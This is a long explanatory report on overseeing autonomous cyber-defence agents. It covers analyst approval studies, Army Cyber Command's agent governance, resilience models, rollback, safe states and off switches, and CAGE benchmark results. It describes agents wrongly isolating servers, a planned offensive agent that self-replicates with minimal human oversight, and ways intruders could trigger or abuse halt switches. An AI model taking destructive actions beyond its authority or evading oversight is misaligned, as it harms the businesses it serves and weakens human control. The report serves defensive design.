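| Part of the draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| The recommended action | 74 of 108 (69%) |

The Companion classified 70 alerts as malicious or uncertain. Analysts removed its recommended action from 34 of those reports, in two cases because someone had already taken the action. If the Companion had been able to carry out its recommendations, it would have acted against an analyst's judgement in 32 of the 70 cases, or nearly half.

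Local knowledge explains some of the difference. The Companion was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same service, which lets people reach their own computers from outside the network. Such access can look suspicious, but the analysts knew that students at this university often use the service. A short note in the Companion's instructions might have settled most of these cases, so they are as much evidence for giving agents better context as for human approval.

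The study doesn't show how often the analysts or the Companion were right, because the analysts read the Companion's reasoning before they decided and nobody investigated the same alerts independently. The analysts never added an action that the Companion had not proposed, and they raised the seriousness of its verdict on only two tickets. The Companion may have missed very little, or the analysts may have missed the same attacks. The results are therefore better evidence that people restrain an agent that overreacts than that they catch what it misses.

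Banstola and colleagues found that analysts became much more willing to use the Companion after it began attaching screenshots from the original tools, which let them see that the model had not invented a result. But a genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. In one case, an alert included a link to a malware sample as background reading. The Companion looked up the sample, which was real malware, and reported malware on the computer, though nothing connected the two. A supervisor has to check both that the evidence is authentic and that it concerns the right machine.

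For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Analysts already spend much of their time on false alarms, which tires them and makes them more likely to overlook a real attack. One manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. The practitioners expect that as they hand more work to language models, the main danger will shift from false alarms to attacks that everyone misses because they relied on the model.

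The practitioners disagreed about automated responses. One analyst considered them too risky, while another pointed out that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Security chiefs said the number of alerts made automation essential. These are opinions from people who volunteered to discuss language models, and Thurner and colleagues did not measure anyone's error rate. Some of the disagreement disappears once the action is specified, because locking one account for a night is much less serious than locking 600.

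Controlled experiments on security analysts would help, but they are rare. Anyone supervising a defence agent faces a situation where one kind of error does more harm than the other, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that studies of how different confidence signals affect analysts' decisions are especially scarce for such situations.

### Over-reliance in other fields

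Researchers in other fields have studied automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Too many false alarms can instead lead people to ignore the system. An engineer might therefore approve every request from an agent that is usually right, or stop reading its requests if it is usually wrong.

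In a pathology experiment, medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw advice from an AI system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that they switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, about 7% of all assessments. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate was probably higher when it was wrong. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. If the same holds for an engineer working under time pressure at night, counting errors alone would understate the danger.

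The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. Participants corrected fewer mistakes if they had a more favourable view of AI or if a correction took extra work. The wholesaler should therefore make rejecting a request as easy as approving it. A tired engineer has a reason to approve if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation.

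Training or selection may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. On easy examples where the AI gave wrong advice, the odds that a West Point participant followed it were about 61% lower, though the 95% range is wide, from 19% to 81%. The estimate is adjusted for attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. The comparison can't show whether military training caused the difference or whether the academy attracts people who are harder to mislead.

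These results may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The other four all used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, and the evidence of bias was also much weaker in studies where experts did their real jobs. Security analysts are experts, but those who handle hundreds of similar alerts in a shift may start to behave more like the online workers.

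One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The wholesaler's engineer could look at the evidence, record a judgement and only then see what the agent proposes. This takes time, so it suits slow decisions such as whether to wipe a server. Adding an explanation is less dependable, because explanations can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out from scratch.

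The firm also needs a way to tell whether its engineers are checking the agent's requests. If 98% of the requests are correct, an engineer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time. Only incorrect requests show whether an engineer is checking, so the firm has to create some for drills. Suppose an engineer receives twenty false requests and approves two. The measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Twenty false requests would expose someone who approves everything, but would not reliably distinguish a good supervisor from a mediocre one.

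### Reviewing what the agent did

After an incident, human reviewers decide whether the agent's action was right, whether to repair any harm and whether to change the agent's authority. They need the agent's logs and a record of what the supervisor saw and did. They should judge the threshold for acting separately from the result, because knowledge that came later can mislead them. Isolating a server on a 30% chance of an attack may have been sensible even if the alert turned out to be false.

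The written record may also suggest more certainty than the analysts had. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from 26 of the 108 tickets in their study. This makes a report easier to read, and the analysts may have had good reasons to be sure. But if one of those alerts turned out to be an attack, a reviewer who read only the ticket would not know that the statement had been there. The firm should keep the agent's original output alongside the final report.

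Review becomes a formality when the agent writes the explanation and a person signs it, or when the engineer who approved an action is the only one to review it. It also fails if the firm looks only at incidents that caused complaints. A missed intrusion may produce no complaint for months, so reviewers should examine a random sample of alerts on which the agent did nothing. They also need the power to withdraw one of the agent's permissions the same day they find a mistake, or the agent may repeat it while a committee decides what to do.

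### Army Cyber Command's agents in late 2026

US Army Cyber Command offers an example of oversight at several of these stages. Nearly all the public information about this example comes from the command's own officers, chiefly its commander, Eubank, so it is the command's own account rather than an independent evaluation.

The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for work that its cyber personnel already do. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that each agent trains for a specific job, such as data engineer, host analyst or exploitation analyst. Each agent must receive the command's "Job Qualification Readiness" approval before a mission. According to DefenseScoop, the agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and people retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the military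 network.

Familiar job titles help the command decide what each agent should know and which tools it needs, but they can also lead people to trust an agent too much. A person who passes an analyst's exam usually has common sense that the exam doesn't test, while an agent may pass it and still mistake a routine backup for data theft.

According to MeriTalk (2026), Eubank says every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. People examine the agents' work and retrain the agents if necessary. Riley Ceder of Military Times reports that a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may perform a task unsupervised or still needs a person. Deciding task by task is sensible, because success at writing reports is weak evidence that an agent should be allowed to block traffic. The board will need to see failures and near misses as well as completed tasks, or it will tend to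 approve whatever agents do most often.

Daily checks may be hard to sustain. Eubank also said an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. If so, the agent produces about three months of an officer's work each day, which is more than anyone can read closely before the next day's check. The team would have to examine a sample, use other software to find unusual results, or slow the agent down. Eubank's public remarks don't include figures on how often the checks find mistakes.

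In *Speed as a Weapon*, an article from the command, Garrett (2026) describes how its software shifts soldiers' attention from searching data for threats to assessing threats the AI has already found. This should save a great deal of time, but it also makes errors of omission more likely, because a soldier who only assesses the AI's findings is less likely to notice an attack the AI missed.

Eubank has said that the command has "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", TechRadar reports. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* gives the same account and adds that 17 agent-based teams scan the military network every day. Eubank's statement would remain true even if a commander let an agent act alone, because in the military the commander accepts the risk. It would be more informative to know which actions an agent may take before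 anyone approves them, but the Army has not settled this, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Eubank said the issue would be whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent take action.

He also said in October that none of the command's agents had yet strayed. That is encouraging, but the agents have few opportunities to stray while scanning a network and drafting reports under close supervision. A clean record will mean more once they can isolate machines.

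The command does not apply the same caution to every agent it wants. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that would enter an adversary's network, copy themselves to other devices and delete themselves afterwards. It is not known whether a working version exists. According to the project's page, such an agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". An agent hiding in an enemy network can't easily ask for permission, since its messages might expose it. The contrast suggests that the command supervises its current agents closely because of their tasks and their novelty, not because it has a general rule that a person must approve what an agent does.

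### Matching oversight to the action

The wholesaler can use the governance board's approach and decide on human oversight separately for each kind of action, considering how fast the attack is, whether anyone can undo the response and who else the response affects. A possible arrangement follows.

| Kind of action | Approval before | Supervision during | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert without acting | None | None | A random sample every week |
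| Ending one user's session | None | None | A random sample every week |
| Isolating a laptop, or a web server that has a working spare | None | The engineer receives a notice and can reconnect it | All complaints and a random sample |
| Isolating a file server that only the firm uses, during a fast attack | None | The agent calls the engineer at once, who decides how long the isolation lasts | Every case |
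| Isolating a file server during a slow theft of data, or one that outside customers rely on | On-call engineer | The engineer checks which services have stopped | Every case, including the cost of waiting |
| Isolating an identity server or the last working web server | On-call engineer | The engineer moves users to another server where possible | Every case, and every rejected request |
| Wiping a machine, deleting data or restoring over existing files | On-call engineer and the data's owner, after the agent has isolated the machine | The engineer can stop before the next machine | Every case |
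| Revoking all employees' credentials | Two senior managers | The engineer confirms that the emergency account works | Every case |
| Widening the agent's own permissions | Authorising official | The engineer watches the first uses of the new permission | After a fixed trial period |

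## Designing the system to survive the agent's failure

Limits and supervision will prevent many of the agent's mistakes but not all of them, so the wholesaler also has to plan for the hours after a wrong isolation. If the agent mistakenly tries to isolate the identity server, the network controller can prevent the failure by rejecting the command. If the command gets through, a second identity server lets employees keep logging in, so the business continues. Engineers then restore normal service by reconnecting the first server.

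Cyber resilience is the ability to keep performing a mission during an attack or failure and to recover afterwards. It makes each outage smaller or shorter, while prevention makes outages rarer. It also helps with mistakes that nobody predicted, since a spare server is useful whatever took the main one offline.

### What NIST asks of a resilient system

NIST's guide to the subject is Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021). It assumes that attackers will get through an organisation's defences and stay inside for a long time. The table applies the guide's four goals to a faulty agent at the wholesaler.

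| Goal | Meaning | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay prepared for trouble | Engineers have a written plan for a day on which the agent isolates the wrong servers. |
| Withstand | Keep essential functions going | Staff take urgent orders by phone while the online shop is down. |
| Recover | Restore functions during and after the trouble | Engineers reconnect the servers in an order that brings back sales first. |
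| Adapt | Change functions or technology as conditions change | The firm adds a second stock database after losing the only one twice. |

The guide focuses mostly on skilled, persistent attackers, but it also counts power failures and overloads as adversity, so the goals apply when the agent is faulty too.

Ross and colleagues break the goals down into eight objectives, including preventing attacks, continuing essential functions, limiting damage and restoring functions. An agent that isolates servers mainly limits damage. If a firm pays for the agent by cutting its backup budget, it will be better at limiting damage but worse at restoring functions, and may be less resilient overall.

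The guide also distinguishes techniques that depend on detecting trouble from those that don't. Spare equipment, varied software and a network divided into fixed segments help even if nobody notices an attack, while automatic responses and isolation on demand start only after a suspicious sign or a warning. A defence agent may run all of a firm's automatic responses, so the firm can lose them at once when the agent breaks.

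The wholesaler should therefore check that it could survive an overnight attack using only the techniques that don't depend on detecting it. For example, if the accounts department and the warehouse are on separate network segments, ransomware in accounts will have trouble reaching the stock database even while the agent is switched off.

Ross and colleagues warn that during recovery it is hard to know how far to trust restored functions, and that an attacker may use the confusion to get back in. A faulty agent adds to that confusion. Suppose it isolates forty servers overnight, two of which an intruder controls. A manager who is losing orders will want to reconnect all forty, so the engineers need a quick way to tell which are safe, such as comparing each server's software with a known good copy.

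### Preparing for surprises

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, and much of it concerns events that no plan covers. It often deals with events that ordinary reliability assessments leave out as too unlikely, according to *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026). The review *Do Resilience Metrics of Water Distribution Systems Really Assess Resilience?* (2023) calls resilience "a strategy for coping with ignorance", because a resilient system can adapt to conditions its designers never specified.

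In this view, people's work varies from day to day, and the same variation produces both successes and failures. An organisation can't become safe just by eliminating the variation. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) lists four abilities it needs: responding to disturbances, monitoring flexibly, anticipating disruptions and learning from experience.

Learning from an incident includes studying what went well. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the stock database one night, but no order is late because a warehouse supervisor happened to print the next day's orders. Reviewers who looked only for damage would close the case. They would do better to find out why no order was late and make printing the orders routine.

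Woods coined "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when demands exceed what it was built for. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) explains that such a system shifts to a new way of working, with new resources, responses and priorities. The opposite is brittleness, where a system copes up to a point and then loses its ability to adapt as stress grows.

The wholesaler's plan covers the loss of one identity server. But a network reorganisation could accidentally give the agent access to the second one as well, and the agent could then isolate both while the engineer who knows them best is on a plane. The firm would cope only if somebody else understood the network well enough to improvise, had the authority to do it and wasn't already busy. Keeping such a person available costs money, and the expense looks wasteful when nothing is going wrong.

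The NIST guide is the more practical of the two approaches for a firm whose defender may fail, because it names functions and techniques that the firm can budget for. Resilience engineering adds a reason to keep spare people and some freedom to act, but it gives little help in deciding how much of either. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* finds that the field still has basic problems defining, modelling and measuring resilience. It also criticises the field for aiming to return a system to one normal state instead of allowing a new one. This second criticism seems unfair to Woods, whose idea is about changing how a system works.

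Resilience engineering also gives a reason not to make the limits too rigid. If only the network controller could reconnect a server, a deceived employee couldn't reconnect an infected one, but an engineer also couldn't restore a connection by plugging in a cable if the controller failed.

### A model of malware against defence

A common way to measure resilience is to attack a system during a test mission and divide its average performance by its normal performance. This gives a single score, but a good score could come from a strong defence or a feeble attack. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, proposed an equation that separates the two:

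*dF*/*dt* = (*F*<sub>N</sub> − *F*)*B* − *FM*

- *F* is functionality, the rate at which the system is accomplishing its mission at time *t*. *dF*/*dt* is how fast that rate is changing.
- *F*<sub>N</sub> is normal functionality, which the model treats as constant.
- *M* is the impact of the malware. It removes a share of the remaining functionality each second.
- *B* is the impact of the "bonware", which restores a share of the missing functionality each second. Bonware includes defensive software and also physical features, such as a cooling system that is slow to overheat.

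The simplest case is one in which *M* and *B* stay constant. Functionality stops changing when the malware's damage equals the repairs, so (*F*<sub>N</sub> − *F*)*B* = *FM*. Solving for *F* gives the level at which the system settles:

*F*<sub>∞</sub> = *F*<sub>N</sub> × *B* / (*M* + *B*)

The gap between the current level and *F*<sub>∞</sub> shrinks exponentially at the rate *M* + *B*, so

*F*(*t*) = *F*<sub>∞</sub> + (*F*(0) − *F*<sub>∞</sub>)*e*<sup>−(*M* + *B*)*t*</sup>

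For example, suppose *M* is 0.01 per second, *B* is 0.04 per second, and the vehicle starts at normal functionality. Its functionality drops to 87% after 20 seconds and settles at 80%. Doubling *B* would raise the final level only to 89%. Full recovery requires *M* to fall to zero, which means removing the malware as well as repairing its damage.

Kott and colleagues also made a version in which malware and defence succeed at random moments. The average of many runs approaches the smooth curve, but individual runs scatter around it. A convoy commander gets only one run, which may turn out worse than the average.

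### A cooling fan that would not switch off

The same research group tested the equation in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023). They connected a Toyota test kit, which contains the kind of small computers that control a car, to a simulated light military vehicle. An automated driver steered the vehicle over simulated roads and hills.

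In the experiment, malware on the fan controller kept the engine's cooling fan running. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which leaves about 25% less torque for the wheels. The defence monitored the coolant temperature, waited to confirm that the anomaly persisted, and then replaced the controller's software. This took the controller offline for 20 seconds. The researchers simulated the controller and the malware's effects in software and used no real malware.

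| | Early attack | Late attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | 283 s | 619 s |
| Effect begins | 307 s | 669 s |
| Recovery begins | 408 s | 774 s |
| Fitted *M* | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Fitted *B* | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Loss of fuel efficiency while the curves differed | 10.76% | 11.42% |

The fitted values hardly changed with the timing of the attack. This is encouraging, because a useful measure of the vehicle's resilience shouldn't depend on when the attack happens. But the evidence comes from only two runs, with one type of attack and one measure of performance. Ellis and colleagues planned to repeat such experiments with a real military vehicle.

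In the early attack, the fitted values imply a total loss equal to about 43 seconds of normal functionality, of which about 32 came before the repair took effect. Starting the repair sooner would therefore have saved more than repairing faster. But the defence waited to avoid reacting to a false alarm, and a shorter wait would have made mistaken repairs more likely. The experiment doesn't measure how often those would happen.

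*Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) applies the approach to a truck that is attacked while driving its route. With such tests, developers can find out whether a new defensive feature makes a vehicle more or less resilient, and buyers can specify a required level of resilience in a contract.

Buyers should be careful with scores that combine several objectives. Ellis and colleagues combine them with a root-mean-square, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. If driving and navigating are equally important objectives for the convoy's vehicle, and the engine works perfectly but the map is unavailable for the whole mission, the combined score is still 71%. Buyers should also set a minimum score for each essential function.

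### Adding the agent's own mistakes

The equation can't represent false containment, which is a more serious gap for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent. Kott and colleagues assume that *B* is never negative, meaning that the defence never does harm. If there is no malware and the system starts at normal functionality, the equation keeps it there for ever.

A simple extension is to add a term *H* for the harm the defence does:

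*dF*/*dt* = (*F*<sub>N</sub> − *F*)*B* − *F*(*M* + *H*)

If *H* is 0.01 and *B* is 0.04, the system settles at 80% of normal functionality even without malware, just as it did under attack. If the agent also carries out all the repairs, its failure can raise *H* and reduce *B* to zero at the same time, and functionality then decays towards zero. Some of *B* therefore has to come from people or equipment that keep working when the agent fails.

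The wholesaler can also use lost functionality to compare attacks with the agent's mistakes. A function-hour is one hour of full service, so a service that runs at half strength for two hours loses one function-hour. In an illustrative year, the firm suffers one serious attack and loses 6 function-hours to it without an agent, or 0.2 with one. But the agent also wrongly halves the service for two hours, 24 times a year.

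| Case | Lost to the attack | Lost to mistakes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent, two hours to recover | 0.2 | 24 × ½ × 2 = 24 | 24.2 |
| Agent, ten-minute rollback | 0.2 | 24 × ½ × ⅙ = 2 | 2.2 |

The agent prevents about 97% of the loss from the attack but still makes the firm four times worse off. With ten-minute rollback, the firm is much better off, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes. To reach the same total without faster rollback, the developers would have to eliminate 22 of the 24 mistakes. The break-even point is a rollback time of about 29 minutes per mistake.

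Rollback will sometimes fail. If one attempt in ten fails and the service stays at half strength for the full two hours, the total rises to 4.4 function-hours. The agent is still worth having, but by a much smaller margin.

Function-hours also give every hour the same weight, although losing half an hour on a Sunday night is much less serious than losing it just before the last delivery van leaves. A complete 24-hour outage would lose as many function-hours as the 24 mistakes combined, but it might also drive customers away for good. The measure leaves out stolen data. It is best for comparing ways to recover from the same kind of outage.

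### Rollback that works at three in the morning

To make an action reversible, the firm has to prepare before the agent takes it. Just before isolating a server, the network controller can save the server's connection settings and the command to restore them, somewhere the agent can't change them. After rollback, the firm should check the result from outside, for instance by placing a test order, because a server that reports itself as healthy may still be unreachable for customers.

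*SecODD* calls for rollback instructions that list what must be true before and after the rollback, which other systems are involved, what privileges the operator needs and the order in which to restore systems. The order matters because a web server that comes back before its database will show customers an error page. Staff must rehearse the instructions. If a rehearsal fails or takes longer than the time allowed, the agent loses the power to take the action that the instructions reverse by itself until a new test succeeds.

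The framework measures recovery time from the start of the rollback, so it leaves out the time before someone notices the mistake. The wholesaler could pass with a ten-minute rollback and still run at half capacity for two hours because nobody noticed the problem. The ten minutes in the calculation above must include that delay, so the controller should start timing when it isolates the server. It should also run the test order immediately after each isolation.

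Fast rollback also helps intruders when the agent was right to isolate a server. Suppose an engineer reverses a correct isolation in one attack out of ten, and that attack does its full 6 function-hours of damage. The average loss per attack rises from 0.2 to about 0.8 function-hours. A partial rollback reduces this risk. The engineer first reconnects the server to customers but keeps it cut off from other internal servers, then restores the other connections after a closer look. This only works for servers that can do something useful without the others.

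Saved settings can also be out of date. If an engineer tightens a firewall rule an hour after the isolation, restoring the old settings will loosen it again. The controller should reverse only the changes the agent made and ask an engineer about any that conflict with later ones.

### A safe state and its off switch

Sometimes the agent itself is the problem, and reversing one action doesn't help because the agent will take another. The firm then needs a safe state, a reduced mode in which the agent is halted or nearly powerless and the defended system still runs.

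When the wholesaler stops the agent's software, it also has to cancel queued commands and revoke the agent's credentials, or another copy of the agent may carry on. It must also decide which isolated servers to reconnect. Reconnecting all of them could let an intruder back into the network, but leaving them all offline could keep the business closed. The wholesaler might set a rule that the last working server for each service is reconnected immediately under an engineer's supervision, while the others stay offline until they have been checked.

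*SecODD* requires at least two independent ways to halt the agent. This is sensible because one may depend on a server the agent has isolated. If each works 95% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in 400 attempts. But each extra switch also gives an intruder another way to turn off the defence. Requiring two people to agree would make the switches harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency.

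An attacker can also trigger a safe state without touching the switch. In one attack in *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience*, malware forces the truck into "limp home", a mode meant to protect it. If the wholesaler's agent halts itself after three failed integrity checks, an intruder may only need to cause three failures to stop it.

The firm can make a halt less useful to intruders by leaving a simpler defence running, such as a fixed playbook that isolates laptops. The agent should be easy to halt and hard to restart. For example, one engineer might be allowed to stop it, while restarting it requires two people and an explanation of why it stopped. An engineer should also look for an intruder after every halt, even one that seems to be a technical fault.

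### Keeping a mistake small

Staged release and caps on the agent's actions, such as the hourly limit on isolations, reduce how much can go wrong before anyone reacts. *SecODD* lists the lack of any such cap among the causes of the mass lockout. The network controller should count the isolations, because an agent that has lost track of what it isolated will also miscount.

An agent limited to isolating five servers an hour can still isolate forty in an eight-hour night. The wholesaler therefore also needs a cap on how many servers may be offline at once, perhaps ten in total and no more than half the servers behind any one service.

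Caps on isolations do the most damage during a real, fast attack. If ransomware reaches a new server every two minutes, the agent uses up its five isolations in ten minutes and cannot isolate any servers infected after that. The firm could let the agent then switch to a milder action, such as blocking traffic between segments for a few minutes, provided the firm has checked what that would disrupt. It could also let the on-call engineer raise the cap, although this requires the engineer to be awake.

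The same thinking applies to new versions of the agent, which can be released in stages. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages were so large partly because a faulty change spread widely before anyone could stop it. The wholesaler could give a new version control of three servers for a week, then thirty, then all 300, and return to the old version if isolations rise unexpectedly. The first three should include different kinds of server, since a version that works on test machines may still fail on the stock database.

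A small first stage will miss rare faults. Suppose the new version wrongly isolates each server on one day in 1,000. A seven-day trial on three servers would have only about a 2% chance of revealing this, but across all 300 servers the firm would see a wrong isolation roughly every three days. A week-long trial may also miss the month-end accounts run.

A slow rollout is also risky if the update fixes a hole that attackers are already using. The firm could shorten the stages for an urgent fix, but should keep at least one short stage and a tested way to undo the update, because a faulty update that reaches every server within seconds leaves no healthy ones to fall back on.

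### Recovering and working without the agent

Engineers can't undo the agent's mistakes through systems that it has switched off, so they need an independent recovery channel, which is a separate route to the servers. The wholesaler already has an emergency account that works without either identity server. It also needs a separate management network or physical access to the machines, backups that the agent can't delete, and a phone list on paper. Calls to the on-call engineer should not depend on the company's mail server, because the agent might isolate that too.

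Two channels may share a dependency that nobody noticed. The office network and the emergency connection could both run through the same internet provider, or the passwords for the emergency account could be in a vault that requires a normal login. Drawing a diagram helps, but a better check is to spend a quiet weekend blocking everything the agent can block and seeing whether the engineers can still get in.

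An emergency account with power over every server would give an intruder who got into it the same power. The firm can keep the password in a safe and have each login set off an alarm on a system the account can't control. Stricter protection makes the account harder to reach in an emergency, so the firm should measure how long it takes to open the safe and log in.

Manual fallback means people do the agent's work, the work of the systems it has switched off, or both. At the wholesaler, engineers would handle alerts themselves while sales staff took orders by phone. In the convoy's vehicle, the crew would navigate with a paper map. The firm needs written instructions, enough people on each shift and a clear rule about who can order the switch to manual work.

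A fallback usually provides less than full service. For example, the truck's backup controller in *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* performs worse than the main one. If an online shop closes for two hours and phone staff can handle only 20% of normal orders, the firm still loses 1.6 function-hours, compared with 2 if it took no phone orders. The firm should therefore decide beforehand which customers to serve first. A medicine supplier would start with pharmacies that have urgent prescriptions.

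People are also likely to lose practice as the agent takes over their work. An engineer who used to isolate servers every week may now do it only twice a year, and new employees may never have done it. The instructions for doing the work manually can become wrong without anyone noticing, and a firm that has dismissed its night shift will have nobody to follow them overnight.

The wholesaler could put the agent in *SecODD*'s advisory state for one morning a month and hide its suggestions until engineers have decided how to handle the alerts themselves. This keeps them in practice and shows how many alerts they can manage. Responses will be slower that morning, so the firm should keep the date secret and let the agent resume control if a real attack begins.

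## Testing the agent before and after authorisation

The wholesaler can't set a threshold, write an envelope or plan a rollback without knowing how often its agent makes mistakes. It needs to learn this before the mistakes reach customers, so testing starts where mistakes do no harm and moves in stages towards the real network.

| Stage | What it can show | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
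| Simulation | Whether the agent beats simpler defences over thousands of attacks | It does no better than a fixed rule, or it disrupts a network that nobody is attacking |
| Emulated network | Whether it copes with real software, delays and false alerts | It does more damage than it prevents |
| Adversarial testing | Whether someone who is trying can fool it | A tester finds a repeatable way to trigger a harmful action |
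| Shadow mode | How often it would act against the firm's own legitimate activity | Its error rate is too high for the actions planned, or it proposes one action the firm could not survive |
| Limited live use | What its actions do to real services, and whether people can reverse them | A rollback fails, or the agent acts outside its envelope |
| Wider authority | Whether earlier results hold for new machines and actions | Mistakes exceed the number agreed beforehand |

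Before each stage begins, the firm should write down which results would make it stop, because a team that has spent six months on an agent will find it easy to explain away a bad result. An agent that fails should be repaired and then go back at least one stage, since fixing one mistake can introduce another.

### The CybORG simulator and the CAGE challenges

Researchers often test defence agents in the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), a program that simulates a network, its users and an attacker. Its designers also described an emulator built from virtual machines, but the public releases contain only the simulator, as *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) points out. CybORG is the basis of the CAGE Challenges, four public competitions run since 2021 by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research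 partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

The second challenge, held in 2022, simulates a small network that supports a factory. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes three segments, which hold users' machines, the servers that support them, and the operational machines. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server. The attacker follows one of three scripts. B-line uses prior knowledge of the layout to take the shortest route, while Meander explores each segment before moving on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

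On each turn the defender picks one of 145 actions by the organisers' count, slightly fewer than the 158 that Lohn and colleagues counted. It can look for signs of an intruder, set up decoys, remove an intruder who has not yet gained full control of a machine, or restore a machine to a clean state. Its score for the turn is

*R* = −0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *r* − 10*i*

Here *h* is the number of ordinary machines the attacker fully controls, and *s* is the number of servers. The formula excludes the attacker's starting machine because the defender can never clean it. *r* is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and *i* is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

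The *r* term is the only penalty for disrupting users, and it is the same for every machine, so an agent trained on this score would treat restoring the wholesaler's identity server as no worse than restoring a spare laptop.

The table gives the average points lost over 100 turns. The first four rows are the organisers' baselines as Wolk and colleagues list them, and the last is a leading competition entry.

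| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1,134 | 972 |
| Acts at random | 727 | 566 |
| Restores machines by a simple rule | 184 | 193 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 30 | 22 |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | 14 | 17 |

A hierarchical agent may contain several policies, each trained against a different attacker, and a selector that identifies the attacker. Kiely and colleagues found this approach the most effective, but it is unusually well suited to a competition where attackers follow a few known scripts. The wholesaler's intruder won't follow one of them. Neither paper's results table includes the Sleep attacker, though a trial with no attack is the most direct test for false containment. The simulator also had faults, and *CybORG++* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, provides a debugged version.

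The fourth challenge, which TTCP (2024) ran from February to May 2024, is larger and measures harm to users more directly. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. Five defenders guard different parts of these networks and can also block traffic between zones. Simulated employees occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The defenders lose points when employees can't work or reach a service, even if a defender caused the interruption.

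### What a CAGE score leaves out

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran the two defenders from the fourth challenge whose code and trained models are public. KEEP scored −191.34 and H-MARL Expert −131.34, both close to the published results. They found that the simulator deducts one point for every restore, a penalty that the reward tables in the challenge's instructions don't list. This penalty accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's loss and about four-fifths of the gap between the two defenders. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restores were correct.

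Chance also affects the scores. Two identical policies can score up to 14.9 points apart on the same 100 simulated attacks, while first and second place on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart. When Rice and colleagues switched to an attacker that focuses on doing damage, both defenders lost about six times as much.

The simulator also silently discards any command that reaches a defender still carrying out its last one, so a researcher who counts the agent's commands will include some that never took effect. The wholesaler can make the same mistake in its own tests if it relies on the agent's log, so it should record what the network controller did.

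Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses in production a response policy learned by reinforcement learning. A vendor with a good CAGE score has shown that its agent can learn a difficult game, which is a reason to test the agent further.

### Language models as defenders

Early results for language models were poor. In the fourth CAGE challenge, Castro and colleagues compared a team of five agents built on GPT-4o-mini with a team of KEEP agents. The language-model team lost 2,547 points on average, while the KEEP team lost 493. The language-model runs also took about 104 times as long. Against an attacker that targeted important services, the language-model team did worse than no defence.

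Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per experiment and left the scoring rules out of the prompt to see how the model would reason about a realistic network. They also think the score was part of the problem, because it barely changes when an intruder controls a machine without interrupting anyone's work.

More recent results favour language models. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) used Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. One controller chose which network segment to defend, and another chose whether to place a decoy there, isolate a machine or do nothing. The table compares using reinforcement learning (RL) for both controllers with using the language model Llama-3.3-70B for both.

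| Machines in the network | Turns on which the attacker spread: RL | Language model | Turns on which the attacker disrupted its target: RL | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.32% | 1.15% | 1.22% | 0.10% |
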